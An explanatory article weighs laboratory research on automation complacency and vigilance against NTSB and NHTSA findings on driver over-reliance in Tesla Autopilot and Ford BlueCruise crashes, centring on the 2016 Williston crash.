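# Did laboratory research on trust in automation anticipate the over-reliance found in partial-automation crashes?

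## Partial automation, over-reliance and the two bodies of evidence

Partial driving automation controls a car's steering and speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. Engineers call it Level 2, after the standards body SAE International's scale from 0 to 5. Since 2016, drivers using these systems have run into lorries, fire engines and stopped cars in plain view, and federal investigators have repeatedly cited drivers' over-reliance on the automation as part of the cause.

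Psychologists had studied how people supervise machines in aviation and other industries for decades before the partial-automation crashes, and many had warned that people do it badly. The two bodies of evidence are these experiments and the crash files. Experiments can separate one cause from another, but the volunteers know that no one's life is at risk. The crash files describe real deaths but leave out the drives that ended safely.

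### A motorway drive at Level 2

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) briefly describes Level 2 as a system that helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises constantly and steps in whenever necessary. The levels reflect what a design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver does. According to SAE, someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

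The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how the system works. A driver can switch BlueCruise on only when the car is in the middle of a lane with visible lines on both sides and she is looking ahead with a hand on the wheel. The car then holds the lane and keeps to the speed she has set, slowing behind slower vehicles and speeding up again when the lane clears. On motorways that Ford has mapped and approved, she may take her hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. Elsewhere, or above that speed, the car can go on steering but she has to hold the wheel, and the instrument panel shows a different icon.

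A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions for which engineers designed it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and roadways among the possible limits. According to the magazine SAE Update (2022), the domain of Level 2 systems is typically free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather, and few of these systems monitor traffic lights.

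Even inside that domain, the driver has to respond to hazards the car misses. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for one endangers the vehicles behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, may still act, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to brake for a stationary target at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

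Suppose a car has stopped in her lane 1,000 feet ahead. At 70 mph she covers about 103 feet a second, so she has just under ten seconds. If the sensors miss the stopped car, she hears no warning. This is a silent failure, in which the automation misses a hazard or stops controlling the car without a timely warning. A take-over request is a warning to the driver to resume control. Her Ford also has a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera on the steering column to track her eyes. Other cars monitor attention by measuring the small forces that hands put on the steering wheel. The Ford first alerts her after she has looked away for five seconds, so if she turns to the navigation screen when the stopped car is 1,000 feet away, about half her time is gone before the alert.

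### Names for what goes wrong

If she is reading the screen, or daydreaming with her eyes on the road, when she hits the stopped car, she is disengaged, meaning that she has withdrawn her attention from the driving task. Engineers also use "disengagement" for switching the system off, but here it always refers to the driver. The NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from intentional disengagement, such as texting or watching videos.

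Disengagement describes what she did. Why she did it is a separate matter, and the candidate explanations overlap:

- Over-reliance is using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations outside its design.
- Complacency is narrower. She checks the system less often than its real failures require, usually because it has worked well for some time. Perhaps she has driven this road with BlueCruise two hundred times and it has never let her down.
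- A vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare events the longer a person keeps watch. It requires no trust at all. She could distrust the car and still do worse in the second hour than in the first ten minutes.
- Mode confusion is believing that the automation is in one state when it is in another, for instance that it is steering when it has stopped.

All of them could leave the same wreck.

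Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1997 review of automation in general by two human-factors researchers, Parasuraman and Riley. They defined "use" as an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off, and "misuse" as over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation or using it too little, which they attributed mainly to false alarms. When the hazard is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one object in 10,000 is a stopped car, a car whose sensor misjudges one in 100 of the other objects will brake needlessly about a hundred times for each time it brakes with good reason. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance.

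Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, noted that research had found both misuse and disuse to be common. The Ford cut-off suggests why it is hard to reduce both at once. Owners may well switch off a system that brakes for bridges. A system that ignores stationary objects at 70 mph gives a smoother ride, but the smoother ride gives owners less reason to watch for those objects themselves.

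"Misuse" implies intent in ordinary English but not in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and a driver can over-rely on a car without deciding to. The NTSB uses the word both ways, so "over-reliance" is clearer for the general failing and "deliberate misuse" for cases where the driver knew better.

### How the experiments work

In a typical simulator study, a few dozen volunteers take turns in a mock-up of a car facing a projected road. The experimenter explains what the automation does and lets each person practise. The experimenter then randomly assigns each volunteer to drive with the automation or by hand, or has everyone do both in varying order. Most of the drive is uneventful, until the car ahead swerves away to reveal a stopped one, for example, or the lane markings fade and the automation drifts. In some versions the driver gets a take-over request, and in others the automation fails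 without warning. A test-track study follows the same plan with a real car and a soft dummy as the obstacle.

Most such studies use some mixture of four measurements. An eye tracker records where the driver looks, for how long, and the longest single glance away from the road. Reaction time is measured from when the hazard or warning appears to when the driver first brakes or steers. Experimenters count collisions, but because a small study yields few, they often also record time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. At 70 mph, a stopped car 300 feet away is 2.9 seconds from impact. Finally, the volunteers rate their trust in the system on a questionnaire, often before and after the drive. Experimenters ask about trust because, as Lee and See (2004) pointed out in *Trust in Automation*, misuse and disuse may depend on users' feelings and attitudes,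 including trust.

Horrey and Wickens published a simulator study in 2007 on how glances inside the car affect drivers who are steering by hand, and the NTSB drew on it when it analysed the Ford crashes. The hazards in the study were infrequent and began about 2.5 seconds from collision, but only after the driver had looked back at the road. If the hazards had begun during the glance, slow reactions would have shown only that people cannot see what they are not looking at. Drivers still reacted more slowly after longer glances, which suggests that a glance slows reactions even after it ends.

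The method can make people seem more or less careful than they usually are. Volunteers know they are being watched, which probably makes them more careful, but they also know that a simulator cannot hurt them, which may make them less so. Experimenters also cannot wait a year for one failure, so the failures come close together, and expectation affects detection. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, viewers of very brief road clips missed more than half of the sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained any. An experiment with frequent hazards may therefore make people look more watchful than they are on a real motorway.

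### The NTSB and NHTSA

Two US agencies with different jobs produce the crash files. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents in every mode of transport, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB's report on a crash near Williston, Florida, opens by stating that the agency assigns no fault or blame and that nobody may use the report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The agency also cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. After Williston, it asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that partly automated cars should record, and asked the vehicle safety regulator to apply that definition to new cars. In 2026 it closed both requests as "unacceptable action" and issued a new one.

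That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety standards, and its Office of Defects Investigation looks for faults that affect a whole model or fleet. A case begins as a preliminary evaluation (PE in the file number) and may move to an engineering analysis (EA). If the agency believes it has found a defect, it can press the manufacturer to issue a recall.

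The NTSB has files on only a few crashes, but each file is detailed. For the Ford crashes, its staff obtained data from several recorders and needed Ford's help to decrypt some of it. The airbag module held five seconds of speed, braking and steering data from before impact. The driver-monitoring module held five seconds of gaze direction, at five readings a second, and one photograph of the driver taken two seconds before the crash. Another module should have saved images from the forward camera and two seconds of what the car's sensors had detected, but in one of the two crashes it recorded nothing. Investigators also had phone records, toxicology results, police interviews and whatever data the cars had sent to Ford over the air. Ford recorded all the BlueCruise data voluntarily, because no federal rule requires a car to record whether its partial automation was on.

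NHTSA works with many more crashes but has less information about each. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It assessed 446 of them in detail, using onboard video, event data recorders, vehicle logs and other information. Manufacturers reported the other 510 under a 2021 standing order, which requires them to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. For those, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives, plus video and logs for some. It also sent information requests to Tesla and rival manufacturers, and ran comparative tests of their cars.

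The agencies' findings reflect their different purposes. At Williston, the NTSB included the car driver's over-reliance in the probable cause, along with the truck driver's failure to give way, and listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. NHTSA began with the design and treated driver disengagement as a foreseeable result of weak controls. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the NTSB started with misuse and NHTSA with something close to abuse.

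Six NTSB investigations and one NHTSA file contain most of the detail on how drivers behaved.

| Place or file | Date | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida (NTSB) | 7 May 2016 | Tesla Autopilot | Truck failed to yield; car driver inattentive through over-reliance |
| Culver City, California (NTSB) | January 2018 | Tesla Autopilot | Inattention through over-reliance |
| Mountain View, California (NTSB) | March 2018 | Tesla Autopilot | Distraction by a phone game, with over-reliance |
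| Delray Beach, Florida (NTSB) | March 2019 | Tesla Autopilot | Inattention through over-reliance |
| San Antonio, Texas (NTSB) | 24 February 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Distraction, probably by the navigation display, through over-reliance |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania (NTSB) | 3 March 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Alcohol, probable phone use and over-reliance |
| EA22002, formerly PE21020 (NHTSA) | Crashes from 2018 to 2023 | Tesla Autopilot | Driver-engagement controls too weak; recall 23V838 |

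### Four tests for a prediction

After a crash it is easy to find an old paper that seems to have foreseen it. How much credit the paper deserves depends on four questions:

1. Did the prediction appear in print before 7 May 2016, the date of the first fatal crash that the NTSB investigated?
2. Did it name the behaviour that investigators later found?
3. Did it name the right cause?
4. Did it get the size of the effect right?

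The date of an experiment is the easiest thing to check. Experiments done after a crash can still help explain it, but by then everyone knew what to look for.

A prediction about drivers' behaviour has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. One example is the prediction that drivers will look away for longer at a time once they have used the system for a few weeks. The prediction that drivers will be inattentive is too general, because it also fits a great many crashes in cars with no automation.

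Cause is much harder to establish, because no recorder measures over-reliance. Investigators have to infer it from glances, alerts and the absence of braking, and the NTSB interviewed neither of the two Ford drivers. The agency's report on those crashes also cites Parasuraman and Riley when it defines over-reliance, so if its findings match the laboratory's account, that is partly because the investigators had read the laboratory research. Better evidence comes from details that help distinguish over-reliance from rival explanations, such as how far into the drive the crash happened or whether the driver was sober.

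Experiments measure the size of over-reliance as a rate, such as the share of failures that people missed. Crash files do not include safe trips, so they cannot show how many disengaged drivers got home unharmed. NHTSA said that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate with Autopilot uncertain. For a single crash, however, the files can show how many seconds the hazard was in view and when, if ever, the driver braked. These times can be compared with laboratory reaction times. If people in a simulator brake within two seconds, but a driver on the road does not respond to a stopped car that has been visible for ten, slow reflexes do not explain the crash.

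## Complacency: failing to catch what the automation misses

Aviation specialists wrote about complacency for years before anyone measured it. By 1976 NASA's incident-reporting system had a code for people who became less watchful because they wrongly assumed, without good grounds, that all was well, but analysts assigned it by judgement after the event. In an early experiment, in 1989, researchers gave people a simulated air traffic control task with a computer that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. They expected these people to overlook more of the conflicts it missed than people working without the computer would, but the results did not support this.

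### A flight simulation with four gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people each flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy that covers 24 volunteers aged 19 to 43.

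Each volunteer had three jobs on one screen. She did two of them by hand throughout, using a joystick to hold a drifting target in the middle of a window and pumping fuel between tanks to keep the two main ones at a set level. The third job, watching four gauges for temperature and pressure, was mostly automated. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the centre of its scale. If the computer detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The experimenters had told the volunteers that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

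In one group, the computer's performance stayed constant. It always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for others. In the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The idea came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Parasuraman and his colleagues reasoned that people could not settle into a fixed view of a computer whose performance kept changing.

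The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the people whose computer varied in reliability caught more of its misses, and after the fourth ten-minute block they were catching over 80%. The detection rate stayed low among people whose computer had constant reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 paper reports that this group became substantially worse than the other at about 20 minutes.

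The more watchful group did as well as the other group at tracking and fuel management, which suggests that the people with the unchanging computer could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at their other tasks. It also made no difference how reliable the unchanging computer was. People whose computer missed seven faults in every ten minutes did no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two, a result that Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. If complacency were simply trust based on a machine's reliability, the less reliable computer should have made people more watchful. This result implies that a driver could become complacent about a mediocre car as long as it behaved consistently.

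For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the computer off, so the volunteers had to catch every fault themselves. The people who had used the unchanging computer improved but still did worse than the others. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been at least 99% reliable. That was an extrapolation, since no computer in the experiment was nearly that reliable.

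Another experiment in the same report measured supervision more directly. Eighteen people each handed one of the three jobs to the computer, which occasionally made a slight error, such as letting the target drift. The experimenters asked them to note these errors and report them at the end of a block. People reported half of the errors when the computer handled the tracking, 40% when it handled the gauges, and a quarter when it handled the fuel.

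All of these people were busy with something else. When Parasuraman and colleagues took away the joystick and the fuel tanks and left people with only the gauges to monitor, they caught the computer's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability changed. This is an awkward result for anyone who wants to apply the experiment to driving. A driver who uses partial automation as the manual instructs has nothing to do except monitor, which is the condition in which the volunteers did well. The experiment therefore predicts trouble mainly for drivers who find themselves something else to do. (It says less about a driver with nothing to do for hours, because a pointer moved roughly every 40 seconds and kept the volunteers occupied.)

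Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research since 1993 and argued that complacency is mainly a matter of attention, appearing when manual tasks compete with the automated one. They found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They linked it to automation bias, a tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own judgement. People with this bias make errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. Training and instructions do not prevent the bias either. If that is right, a warning in an owner's manual will do little for a driver who has come to expect an alert before anything goes wrong.

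### Cruise control that did not brake

Researchers began running similar tests with cars in the 1990s, when adaptive cruise control was reaching the market. This system handles the braking but the driver still steers, so it is a step below partial automation.

Nilsson (1995), in *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations*, tested drivers in a Swedish simulator in situations beyond the system's limits. The effect of the cruise control varied by situation, but drivers using it had more collisions than drivers without it when approaching a stationary queue. Nilsson suggested that they expected too much of the system, or that their practised reactions no longer suited the situation. A stationary queue is similar to the hazard that the Ford's cruise control does not respond to at motorway speeds, and Nilsson's paper was published 29 years before the Ford crashes.

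Young and Stanton (1997) reported early results from the Southampton Driving Simulator in *Automotive automation*. Automation reduced drivers' workload, and when it failed, a significant proportion of them could not effectively take back control. In one of the first experiments on adaptive cruise control in an emergency, a third of the drivers failed to regain control before they collided.

The figure was even higher in a simulator experiment on automated highways, where half the drivers did not take over when the automation failed. Twenty people drove a normal car and one that controlled its own speed, usually in a convoy with either one second or a quarter of a second between vehicles. When the speed control failed, the car would close to within ten centimetres of the vehicle in front unless the driver took over. The drivers later rated this emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment,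 so some of those who did nothing may have noticed the danger and waited for the car to deal with it. That is a different failure from overlooking a pointer on a gauge, although a crash investigator might find it hard to distinguish the two.

Young and Stanton's explanation also differs from Parasuraman's. Parasuraman's volunteers missed faults when they had too much to do, whereas Young and Stanton thought their drivers had too little to do, and that attention declines when a task demands hardly any of it. Both explanations predict failures to brake, but they imply different remedies. Putting the phone away should help if competing tasks are the problem, but a driver without a phone is still at risk if the problem is underload.

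One experiment found that cruise control caused no loss of safety in emergencies. Sixty people drove for 35 minutes in the US National Advanced Driving Simulator with a cruise control that could handle 12 of the 14 braking events without help. The other two were severe, and the driver had to brake. But each driver got a warning that combined an icon with a sound, a vibration in the seat, a pulse of the brakes, or all three. The warnings may explain why this result differed from those of earlier studies, and complacency matters most when no warning comes. de Winter and Stanton found something similar in a later simulator study in which people drove with imperfect automation while doing a second task. The drivers reacted quickly to things that stood out, such as a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation itself failed at low speed.

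Many experiments on adaptive cruise control recruited people who had never used it, according to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). A novice may be wary of the system or may not know its limits. Either way, she has not had months of trouble-free driving in which to become complacent. If complacency builds up with experience, these experiments would tend to underestimate it.

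### The Williston crash

The man who died near Williston was 40 and often travelled for work. He had bought his Tesla Model S new in 2015. On 7 May 2016 he had finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and was driving to the next one in North Carolina. According to the NTSB, his family said he had slept well all week, and tests found no alcohol or other drugs in his blood. The weather was clear and dry and the sun was high behind him when, at 4:36 p.m., an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the road. The Tesla passed under the trailer at 74 mph, which tore off the car's roof, and continued for about another 910 feet.

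The trip had lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot had been on for 37 of them. The car monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel, which could register even the weight of a resting hand. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time on Autopilot. The longest stretch without detection was nearly six minutes. Seven times a message on the instrument panel told him to hold the wheel, and six times a chime followed. He always responded before the second, louder chime, and the car detected his hands only just after prompting him. He was evidently able to notice the car's signals and act on them.

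The car allowed these gaps because, above 45 mph, the first message came only after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions such as whether there was a vehicle ahead. Four months after the crash, Tesla cut this interval to two or three minutes at those speeds. A European regulation then in preparation would have required a warning after 15 seconds.

The 25 seconds do not show that the driver spent the drive looking at something else. A driver can watch the road closely with his hands in his lap, and the NTSB criticised force on the wheel as a poor measure of attention because driving is mainly a visual task. The measure is just as poor when investigators use it after a crash. No camera faced the driver, and the pictures investigators recovered from the car's camera were unrelated to the crash.

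The Tesla driver's failure to react is stronger evidence. The road runs straight for miles on either side of the junction, with a low crest about 1,132 feet before the point of impact. At 74 mph, that distance gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. A motorist following the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, and thought the car would have to slow down. He reported no glare and nothing blocking the view. So the truck was in view for most or all of the ten seconds, though it was a threat for only part of them. Investigators could not determine how long it was a threat, because some of the truck's engine data were lost when it moved again the next day, but it was long enough for 45 feet of the truck to cross the Tesla's path before the car struck the trailer.

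At 74 mph, a driver who reacted in a second and a half and then braked hard, at about 0.7 g, would have stopped in roughly 425 feet. The driver in this crash neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

The car did not react either. Its emergency braking and collision warning detected slower or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, and Tesla had not designed them to recognise a truck crossing from the side. When NHTSA asked other companies, none said that its 2016 systems could brake for crossing traffic. The failure was therefore silent, like the faults that left the green light on in Parasuraman's experiment, and the driver received no prompt of the kind he had responded to seven times.

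Crossing traffic is rare on the roads Tesla intended the system for. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles join and leave by ramps. US-27A has two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but it also has junctions and private driveways, and the driver could still use Autopilot there. In the flight simulation, the volunteers' computer missed the same kinds of fault throughout, whereas a driver who has learned from motorways that his car handles everything has learned nothing about crossing trucks, because he has met hardly any. His confidence could have been reasonable on the motorway but badly wrong on US-27A. Nobody knows where this driver formed his confidence, but the NTSB concluded that his pattern of use showed both over-reliance and a lack of understanding of the system's limits.

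People also crash on that road without automation. In five years there had been 84 crashes along the ten miles centred on the junction, four of them fatal. The truck driver had a duty to give way and did not. An inattentive man in an ordinary car might also have died there, although he could not have gone nearly six minutes without touching the wheel.

### Why he was not watching

The NTSB stated that the driver was not attentive but could not determine why. His phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. His sister reported a text from him at 4:03 p.m., 33 minutes before the impact, but investigators could not match it to any device. His phone and one of his laptops were too damaged to show whether he had been using them. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. He had collected eight speeding violations in about five years, so he may have been more tolerant of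 risk than most drivers before he owned a Tesla.

Yet in its statement of probable cause, the agency attributes his inattention to over-reliance on the automation. The two statements are compatible if over-reliance explains why he felt free to stop watching and the unknown part is what he did instead. He might have been reading, thinking about the next job, or looking straight at the truck without taking it in. The difference hardly matters for safety recommendations, but the laboratory's account depends on it. If he was busy with a laptop, he was in the same position as Parasuraman's volunteers with their joystick and fuel tanks. If he was staring at the road with nothing to do, Young and Stanton's underload fits better.

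In its report, the NTSB cites four works to support the statement that people are poor at monitoring automation, including the 1993 experiment and the 2010 review. Another of the four is a 2000 paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an odd choice because they doubted that the experiments had demonstrated complacency at all.

### When not checking is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki object that an operator can miss failures even when she checks the automation as often as she should. Someone with several things to watch has to glance at each in turn. How often she should look at any one of them depends on how often it fails, how serious a missed failure would be and what she neglects while looking. If a machine seldom fails, the best strategy may be to look at it seldom, and she will then miss some failures that happen between glances. To show that she is complacent, an experimenter has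 to work out the best rate of checking and show that she checks less often than that, because a low detection rate could also result from a good strategy.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that finds the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify monitoring it less. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. This supports Parasuraman, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it less efficient. The pattern looks more like people starting with a bad strategy and slowly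 learning a better one.

An invented example shows how the calculation changes between the laboratory and the road. Suppose that each look takes one cent's worth of effort. In the laboratory, the computer misses 12 faults an hour, the rate for the better of the two computers in the 1992 report. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so one look every ten seconds catches them all. Suppose that each fault the volunteer also misses costs him 50 cents. On the road, suppose that the car misses one dangerous hazard in 10,000 hours and that the driver has to look every five seconds to catch it. If the driver misses it too, suppose that it costs him $1 million, as an average over scrapes and deaths.

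| Invented figures | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the automation misses | 12 an hour | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Looks needed to catch them | 360 an hour | 720 an hour |
| Cost of looking | $3.60 an hour | $7.20 an hour |
| Cost of one missed failure | $0.50 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss without looking | $6.00 an hour | $100 an hour |

Watching is worth the effort in both cases. The margin is wider on the road, even though failures there are 120,000 times rarer, because each one does so much more harm. With these numbers, a driver would be right to stop watching only if the car missed a dangerous hazard less than about once in 139,000 hours. That threshold counts only the driver's own losses, so stopping might still be wrong once losses to people in other vehicles are included.

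So the objection excuses the driver only if the car is extremely reliable, but it does help explain the driver's behavior. Someone who drives this imaginary car for 500 hours a year has about a 95% chance of getting through the year without meeting a hazard that the car misses. All she experiences is the $7.20 an hour. If she learns from experience, as people mostly do, she will wrongly conclude that looking is a waste of effort, because she hasn't met the rare hazard that makes it matter. The laboratory volunteer could learn otherwise from two missed faults every ten minutes. The real failure rate is also hard to look up because it depends on the road. On US-27A, the automation missed crossing trucks almost every time.

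### Judging the prediction

The research came early enough to have anticipated the crashes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published their paper 23 years before the Williston crash, and by the end of the 1990s researchers had seen drivers in simulators fail to take over from cruise control.

The laboratory studies also predicted that a person supervising steady automation would fail to respond to a problem the automation did not flag, even after being told to supervise it. This prediction was specific enough that it could have been wrong, but the crash at Williston matches it. The driver responded to each of the car's prompts and then did nothing about a truck that triggered no prompt. The simulator studies were even closer to the crash in setting, but their hazards were stationary queues and failed speed controls, and none of those described here involved a truck crossing from the side.

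The laboratory research only partly anticipated the cause of the crash. In the 1993 experiment, complacency depended on two conditions, steady performance by the automation and competing tasks. The first plausibly applied here, since the driver had owned the car for some time and had evidently grown used to keeping his hands off the wheel. Nobody knows whether he had a competing task. The NTSB's finding of over-reliance can't settle this, because it rests partly on the same experiments. A recording of his eyes could have shown whether he was absorbed in something else or idle.

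The Williston crash cannot be used to test whether the experiments measured the size of the effect correctly. Of the drivers who faced a failure, a third in one simulator and half in another did not take over. Crash files cannot provide a comparable share for Autopilot because they leave out the drivers who braked in time. If anything, the experiments probably underestimated the effect, because their failures came within minutes or hours of a person's first use of the system, while an owner may drive for years before encountering one.

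## Vigilance: whether attention fades during a drive

Complacency develops through experience with a machine, but attention can fade even in someone who does not trust the machine. The British scientist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s while studying radar operators. His volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in small, equal steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They had to report the double jumps, and the longer they watched, the more they missed. McWilliams and Ward's *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partial automation, reports that most of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task, after which performance levels off.

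The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied the finding to automation in 1983. She pointed out that automating a job often leaves the former operator to watch the machine. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively when very little happens. A driver supervising a car on a quiet motorway has much the same job, since the scene barely changes and a hazard may not appear for years. Bainbridge had published the general prediction 33 years before the Williston crash.

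In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) checked how closely driving experiments resembled classic vigilance experiments. They listed 18 features drawn from the most-cited vigilance research of each decade, such as a lone observer, rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a long session. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance. Tasks in which both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving had, on average, only 36% of the features. For another 46%, the publications gave too little information to tell.

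These percentages describe experiments, so supervising a real car could be more like Mackworth's test than they suggest. But they are a reason not to assume that results from clocks and radar screens apply to cars. The journal accepted the review five weeks before the Williston crash.

### Spotting badly parked cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested the prediction directly in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Their volunteers supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. Afterwards, the volunteers rated the task demanding and stressful.

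In 2019 the same researchers published a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, who took part for course credit. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, passing a stopped car every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. Each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. The experimenters had taken away phones and watches, so drivers had little to do except monitor the road.

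DeLucia's university, Rice, reported that drivers detected at best about 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over the whole drive, depending on the condition. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods, which fits the older research.

As time went on, drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, an ability the researchers calculated separately from readiness to press the button. Drivers also pressed the button less often for safely parked cars, so they may have become more reluctant to press it as well. The practice drive had contained proportionally more hazards, which could have made them too ready to respond at first.

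The result seems to conflict with the flight simulation described earlier, in which people who only had to monitor four gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently. One likely reason is that the gauge task was easier, since people had ten seconds to notice each fault.

A more recent experiment supports this explanation. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, had 28 people do two one-hour night drives in a simulator, one steering by hand and one supervising the automation. They also looked for badly parked cars, but each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. People responded correctly about 99% of the time in both drives, and their reactions did not slow significantly overall. They reacted slightly faster in the automated drive than in the manual one at first, but this advantage was gone after about 20 minutes. As the automated drive went on, their eyes were closed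 for more of the time and their brain activity showed growing fatigue, but they still rarely missed these obvious hazards.

Körber and colleagues had found a similar split in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, published in 2015, before any of the crashes. During a simulated motorway drive of about 42 minutes, people's minds wandered more towards the end, but their responses to sounds did not consistently slow, according to McWilliams and Ward. Greenlee's clearer results came after the Williston crash, and the 2019 paper mentions recent deaths in partly automated cars to show what lapses in vigilance can lead to. The theory was therefore published well before the crashes, but the strongest evidence from driving was not.

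The truck at Williston was more like Scanlon's hazards than Greenlee's, because it was large and in view for several seconds. If the driver's attention had faded only as much as the volunteers' did in these experiments, the driver should probably have seen it. But Scanlon's volunteers met a badly parked car roughly every 40 seconds, and Greenlee's met 96 an hour at the faster rate. Meeting hazards that often probably kept them more alert than a driver on a real motorway.

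### Too much work or too little

Researchers disagree about why vigilance falls. Young and Stanton favoured the underload theory, which is that people get bored. The overload theory is that continuous watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Drivers therefore need something to do if they are underloaded, but a rest if they are overloaded.

The 2019 experiment favoured the overload theory. Drivers did worse when stopped cars appeared twice as often, and also when they could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. The theory also predicts a steeper decline under heavier demands, but the difference in decline between conditions was not statistically significant.

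Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding* (2023), tried giving drivers more to do. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and viewers had to press a key whenever one crossed the centre line, which happened 68 times. One group had no other task. A recorded voice asked the second group eight easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The third group got eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph.

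Across all three groups, the detection rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last, which means the share of hazards that people missed rose almost fivefold. Average response time increased from 1,028 to 1,114 milliseconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about nine feet in those extra 86 milliseconds.

The general-knowledge questions helped people detect hazards. Those who got them detected 98% of hazards over the whole drive, compared with about 94.5% in each of the other groups, although their responses still slowed. If overload were the only problem, extra questions should have made people worse, and if boredom were the only problem, the questions about the road should have helped too. Mishler and Chen concluded that both theories are partly right. They suggested that any question makes people slightly more alert, but that looking for a speed-limit sign competes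 with looking for hazards and cancels the benefit.

The result suggests that a short spoken exchange might help, but it does not justify using a phone while supervising a car, because eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes are very different from a text conversation. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track trial of such an exchange. Forty people each rode for 50 minutes in a prototype that did not require constant supervision, and some talked briefly with a computer program near the end. The researchers chose a long drive, although earlier work had found signs of fatigue after only 15 minutes of automated driving.

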